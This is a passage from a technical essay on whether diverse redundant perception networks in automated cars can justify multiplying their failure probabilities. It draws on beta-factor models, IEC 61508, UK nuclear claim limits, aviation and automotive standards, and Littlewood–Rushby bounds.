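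They are much less useful for proving one. Suppose that fog accounts for 1% of demands, and that a manufacturer allows one joint miss in 100 million demands, with half of that allowance assigned to fog. Showing that the pair meets the fog limit takes about six million demands in fog. Showing that it meets the limit for the remaining 99% of demands takes almost 600 million more. Concentrating on fog saves work only if engineers have other good reasons to believe that the channels rarely fail together elsewhere. Causes that nobody has thought of are most likely to occur in the conditions they did not test.

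Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road testing, including redundancy, simulation and "high-yield" test routes. They gave high-yield routes their lowest rating for both validity and readiness for use, and concluded that none of the ten could fully replace road testing.

A simulator can put a pedestrian in front of the car millions of times without hurting anybody, and it records exactly what was there, including anything both channels missed. It can also show how the two channels respond to a known shared cause, such as the same fog in front of both sensors.

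It is difficult to show that joint failures are as common in the simulator as on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar objection to testing driving decisions in simulation. A simulator may accurately predict one software version's accident rate, but a new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulator does not model that confusion, it will not predict the resulting accidents.

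If the programmers of a perception simulator model camera faults and lidar faults separately, the simulated faults will be independent because the programmers made them so. Adding fog that affects both sensors introduces one shared cause, but the simulator will still lack any others the programmers left out, such as labelling mistakes or unusual vehicles. Running it for 300 million demands would give a precise joint failure rate for the simulated world, but engineers would still need road data to find out whether that rate applied to real driving.

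## How much credit standards and reliability theory give to diversity

Engineers in other industries also have to decide how much a second channel improves reliability without hundreds of millions of test demands to measure the improvement. Their standards and regulators usually give some credit for redundancy, but far less than multiplying the channels' failure rates would.

### The beta factor

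The best-known model of common-cause failure, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, is the beta-factor model. It adds a single number, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that also disables its redundant partner. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

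The term βp is the probability that a shared cause makes both channels fail, and the squared term is the probability that both fail independently. Reliable channels seldom both fail independently, so the pair's failure probability is close to βp and cannot be lower.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method that gives values of β from 1% to 10% for sensors. The table shows the effect of β at both ends of that range.

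| Each channel fails once in | Pair fails, β = 1% | Pair fails, β = 10% | Pair fails, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demands | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100,000 demands | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |

Cutting each channel's failure probability by a factor of ten cuts the pair's by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a hundred expected if the channels failed independently. For rare failures, β is nearly equal to the failure correlation ρ, so a β of 1% has the same effect as the correlation of 0.01 in the previous section.

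The model assumes that a common cause disables every channel in a group. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, points out that real events sometimes disable only two or three of four components. The model also does not fit a case where fog disables a camera and a lidar but not the radar.

### How engineers score β

IEC (2010) presents the scoring method in an annex to part 6 of the standard as a way to quantify "hardware-related" common-cause failures. Engineers answer 37 yes-or-no questions, add up the points for each "yes" and look up β in a table. The questions fall into eight groups, including physical separation, diversity, maintenance procedures, training and environmental testing. They cover, for example, whether the channels' signal cables run separately, the sensors use different physical principles, and the designers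 know about common-cause failure.

The points also depend on whether automatic tests detect dangerous failures. For the logic that processes the sensors' signals, the resulting β is between 0.5% and 5%.

The method has weaknesses even for hardware. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no explanation of how the standard's points were chosen. SINTEF notes that a real improvement, such as separating two components better, may leave β unchanged because β changes only when the total number of points crosses a threshold.

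Field data also suggest that 10% can be too low. SINTEF reviewed 346 level transmitters, which measure how full a vessel is. Of these, 54 had dangerous failures that had gone undetected, and 13 of the 54 belonged to three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%, which is probably too high because transmitters that failed together did not necessarily back each other up. A second formula, which counts each event as only two failures and tends to give too low a value, still gives 13%.

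### Why a hardware score does not suit networks

Two perception networks could get a low β on this checklist because they run on separate circuit boards in separate cabinets, which has little to do with the mistakes they make. They would get those points even if they had been trained on the same images with the same missing labels. Govardhan Rao and colleagues propose 33 more questions, mostly about human factors and programmable controllers. A checklist for networks would also need questions such as whether both sets of annotators followed the same labelling guide.

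Measured dependence between networks can be well above the standard's range. The misses of the camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared had a correlation of 0.40, four times the highest β the method can give. Those detectors were much less reliable than a car would need, so the figure may not apply to better ones, but it doesn't support assuming a β of 1% or even 10%.

Retraining a network can also change β. In the previous section's retraining example, β rose from 1% to 10% because each channel's misses fell from 100 to 10 while the one shared miss remained. An engineer who kept the old β would have claimed one joint miss in ten million, when the true rate was still one in a million.

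### Claim limits in the nuclear industry

*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says operators should generally not claim that common causes will defeat a redundant system less often than once in 100,000 demands. ONR bases this limit on what it judges current data and methods can support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be once in 10,000 or once in 1,000 demands. ONR would consider a better figure in exceptional cases.

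The limit is stricter for computers. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), an ONR guide for inspectors, gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate anyone can justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

Multiplying the failure rates of two complex computer-based systems would require showing that they tend not to fail on the same demands. ONR says that how to show this is "an open question despite significant research". So if a plant needs better protection than one computer-based system can provide, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware.

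The Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk followed this approach. Its two protection systems together had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. This target was typically split into one failure in 1,000 demands for the computer-based primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary. The case for multiplying these figures relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

ONR may accept two diverse computer-based systems as a special case, but the operator must examine all the relevant technical issues and precedents, obtain an independent assessment of possible common causes, and keep its justification up to date as research progresses. ONR also tells inspectors to be wary of operators who combine several less rigorously developed systems to claim a large reduction in risk. Such systems together should normally be credited with reducing risk by no more than a factor of about ten.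 A car maker that combined several ordinary perception networks would be making a similar argument.

ONR is revising its principles. It consulted on the changes from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the principle on common-cause failure no longer includes the limit of one in 100,000, but it still states that common causes, not the number of redundant units, limit a system's reliability. For programmable systems, the draft allows diversity to reduce the reliability required of each system, provided the design helps to show that the systems do not share systematic faults.

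These limits would be a poor fit for cars because a reactor rarely needs its protection system. If it needs the system once a year, one failure in 100,000 demands means one failure in 100,000 years. A car that had to brake for an obstacle once an hour would fail once in 100,000 hours, and a fleet of 10,000 such cars in constant use would have a failure every ten hours. Cars therefore need stronger claims per demand than reactors, although perception networks are more complex and novel than the systems for which ONR set its limits.

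### Aircraft and cars

Aviation has some of the strictest targets. Catastrophic failures should not occur in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which engineers usually translate into a rate below one per billion flight hours. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If a catastrophic failure can happen in 100 different ways, each can have a rate of at most about one per billion hours.

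Aviation guidance does not let developers reach that target by multiplying the failure rates of different programs. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, treats the protection from dissimilar versions as usually unmeasurable, so developers normally add it as an extra safeguard after the software has met its ordinary verification objectives. They may verify dissimilar versions less thoroughly only if the safety assessment shows that the possible loss of function is acceptable.

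Diverse aircraft software has a good operating record. Littlewood and Rushby report that the parts of Airbus flight controls that use diversity had apparently never failed critically. However, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 because software with no diverse backup filtered spikes out of sensor data poorly.

They also describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault prevented it from sending commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Misjudging one computer's health had therefore disabled both the pumps and the warning. A car that picks the channel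 with the best health score could fail in the same way.

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, gives car makers a different kind of credit. It assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D calling for the most rigorous development. Engineers can divide a level D requirement between two elements that each meet it at level B, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent, which two copies of the same software normally would not be. Engineers first have to analyse dependent failures, including common-cause and cascading failures. If they cannot show sufficient independence, both elements have to meet level D.

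The credit makes the development requirements for each element less demanding, but it does not justify multiplying failure rates. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) add in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* that the edition of the standard then in force "highly recommended" diverse design at level D as a way to detect software errors.

ISO 21448 (2022) comes closer to multiplying the channels' failure probabilities, because it allows easier test targets for redundant channels, as described in the previous section. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, requires a safety argument supported by evidence about the AI system's data, design and testing. A manufacturer that relies on diverse networks would have to justify their diversity in that argument.

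### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby identify one case in which multiplication is legitimate. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, which one of them had worked on. The primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, but the secondary system was simple enough that engineers might have made that claim.

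Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one, and suppose that either can trigger the safety action. A fails on a random demand with probability p_A. The other number, p_B, is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the pair never fails.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
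3. On that assumption, the pair fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on one demand therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect, and the two probabilities multiply.

This gives

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

With two ordinary channels, the failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied, because a difficult demand makes both channels more likely to fail. This is why Littlewood and Miller's formula contains a covariance. Here, a difficult demand cannot affect whether B has a fault. It can expose one, but step 2 already assumes that any fault in B will cause a failure when the other channel fails.

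In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes common to both channels and assume that the pair always fails if such a cause exists:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

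In their example, C is one in 100,000, A fails once in 1,000 demands (p_A), and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect (p_B). The bound is then about one failure in 50,000 demands. If p_A and p_B both improved to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000 because C would not change. They chose this value of C partly with claim limits like ONR's in mind.

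They also describe a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that does not assume that the doubts are independent. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is. Their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that both rates are below that limit. Multiplying the two limits then shows that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

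### Why a trained detector does not qualify

Evidence that a channel is perfect would include a precise specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failure. One failure during the assessment refutes the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. A trained detector cannot plausibly meet this standard, because there is no complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like and detectors make mistakes in ordinary tests. If channel B is certainly imperfect, p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A, so the second channel gets no credit.

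In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the idea to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is negligible in practice. A detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 fails far too often to qualify.

A car could have a simple channel without any learning, such as one that brakes whenever enough lidar points appear in the lane ahead. Engineers might prove that its software follows this rule perfectly, but the bound applies to the whole channel. If a pedestrian's dark coat reflects too little light to produce enough points, the channel will miss the pedestrian even though its software is correct. Such a proof is more useful for simple logic that follows perception, such as the component that counts votes.

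A simple channel may also brake when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this risk is present whenever the system is running, whereas the benefit comes only when a demand occurs. A car spends most of its time on clear road, so a crude obstacle rule could create more danger through needless braking than it prevents.

For two complex channels, *Conservative bounds for the pfd* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) starts from an assessor's confidence that the pair is no worse than independent. A simple calculation shows how much any doubt costs. Suppose that each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the assessor is 90% confident. In the other 10% of cases, the channels might always fail together, so the assessor can claim only

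0.9 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/100,000.

A 10% doubt about independence therefore weakens a reliability claim as much as a β of 10%. Littlewood and Povyakalo also show how to improve such a claim as the pair operates without failing.

### A graded scale of claims

The methods above support claims of different strengths, which the table lists for two channels that each miss one demand in 10,000. Either channel can trigger the brakes. The factors of 10 and 100 are examples.

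| Claim | Pair's miss rate | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | No worse than 1 in 10,000 | Tests of each channel, and good reasons to expect different hard inputs |
| A measured factor, here ten | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 demands that both channels faced, without a joint miss |
| A capped factor, here 100 | 1 in 1 million | A thorough search for shared causes, and records of joint failures in similar pairs that support the cap |
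| Full multiplication | 1 in 100 million | About 300 million demands without a joint miss, or a second channel with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect and no significant common causes |

A manufacturer can safely make the modest claim that diversity brings some benefit. It takes numerical credit for only one channel and treats the other as an extra safeguard, much as aircraft developers do with dissimilar software. Even this claim depends on the either-channel rule, because a two-out-of-three voting system can perform worse than its best channel.

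A measured factor is the strongest claim that joint testing alone can realistically support. To support it, the second channel would have to detect all of the about 30 obstacles that the first would miss in 300,000 demands. These misses must come from separate situations, because 30 frames of the same parked lorry count as one miss.

The factor applies only to the pair it was measured on, and only in similar driving conditions. Popov and colleagues use the Knight–Leveson programs to show the danger of applying it more widely. Pairs with one program from each university failed 64 times less often than single programs, but 30 times more often than they would have if the two programs had failed independently. If better development made every program 100 times more reliable, a pair would fail about once in ten million inputs if the factor of 64 stayed the same, but about once in a billion if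 the factor of 30 did. Nothing in the experiment shows which prediction is better. Van der Meulen and Revilla's results are a reason for caution, because the gain from a second program levelled off as the programs improved.

A capped factor goes beyond what the pair's tests have shown, so engineers need other evidence to support it. They can use records like SINTEF's for hardware, but for networks they would need a history of joint misses by comparable pairs, preferably at the low miss rates a car requires. Without that history, a cap of 100 is a guess, even if engineers have searched carefully for shared causes.

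In practice, developers cannot claim full credit for independence by multiplying the failure probabilities of two trained detectors, because showing that the detectors fail independently takes as much joint testing as measuring the pair's failure rate directly.

### Making a stronger claim possible

Changing which inputs each channel tends to fail on usually helps more than improving its average performance. Engineers can collect the obstacles that the first channel misses, choose the second channel by how many of those it detects, and confirm the choice on new data. ONR lists different working principles, physical methods, manufacturers and design teams as examples of useful diversity. Popov and colleagues find that requiring different designs and methods is a robust strategy in the worst case, even when nobody knows in advance which method will be most reliable.

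Bishop describes pairs of faulty programs that never failed together because one could err only by outputting 1 and the other only by outputting 0. A car maker could try something similar with a second channel that tends to report too many obstacles, though it would have to keep false alarms tolerable.

SINTEF warns that diversity can also lead to more maintenance mistakes, because technicians who maintain many kinds of device become less familiar with each one. A workshop that has to calibrate three kinds of sensors faces the same problem.

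Separate training data and labels remove another group of shared causes of failure. The two fleets should drive in different places, and the annotators should work from separately written guides and check each object in more than one sensor's data. The joint test also needs its own labels.

The car can also leave conditions that degrade both channels. In the earlier example with two cameras, avoiding fog reduced joint misses from one in 10,000 demands to one in 100 million, but this assumed that the car always recognised fog. If it overlooks the fog on one foggy demand in ten, both cameras still miss about one demand in 100,000. To get down to one in a million, the car must recognise the fog on 99% of foggy demands, preferably using something other than the cameras that the fog has impaired. It must also handle any obstacle that appears while it is slowing down or pulling over.
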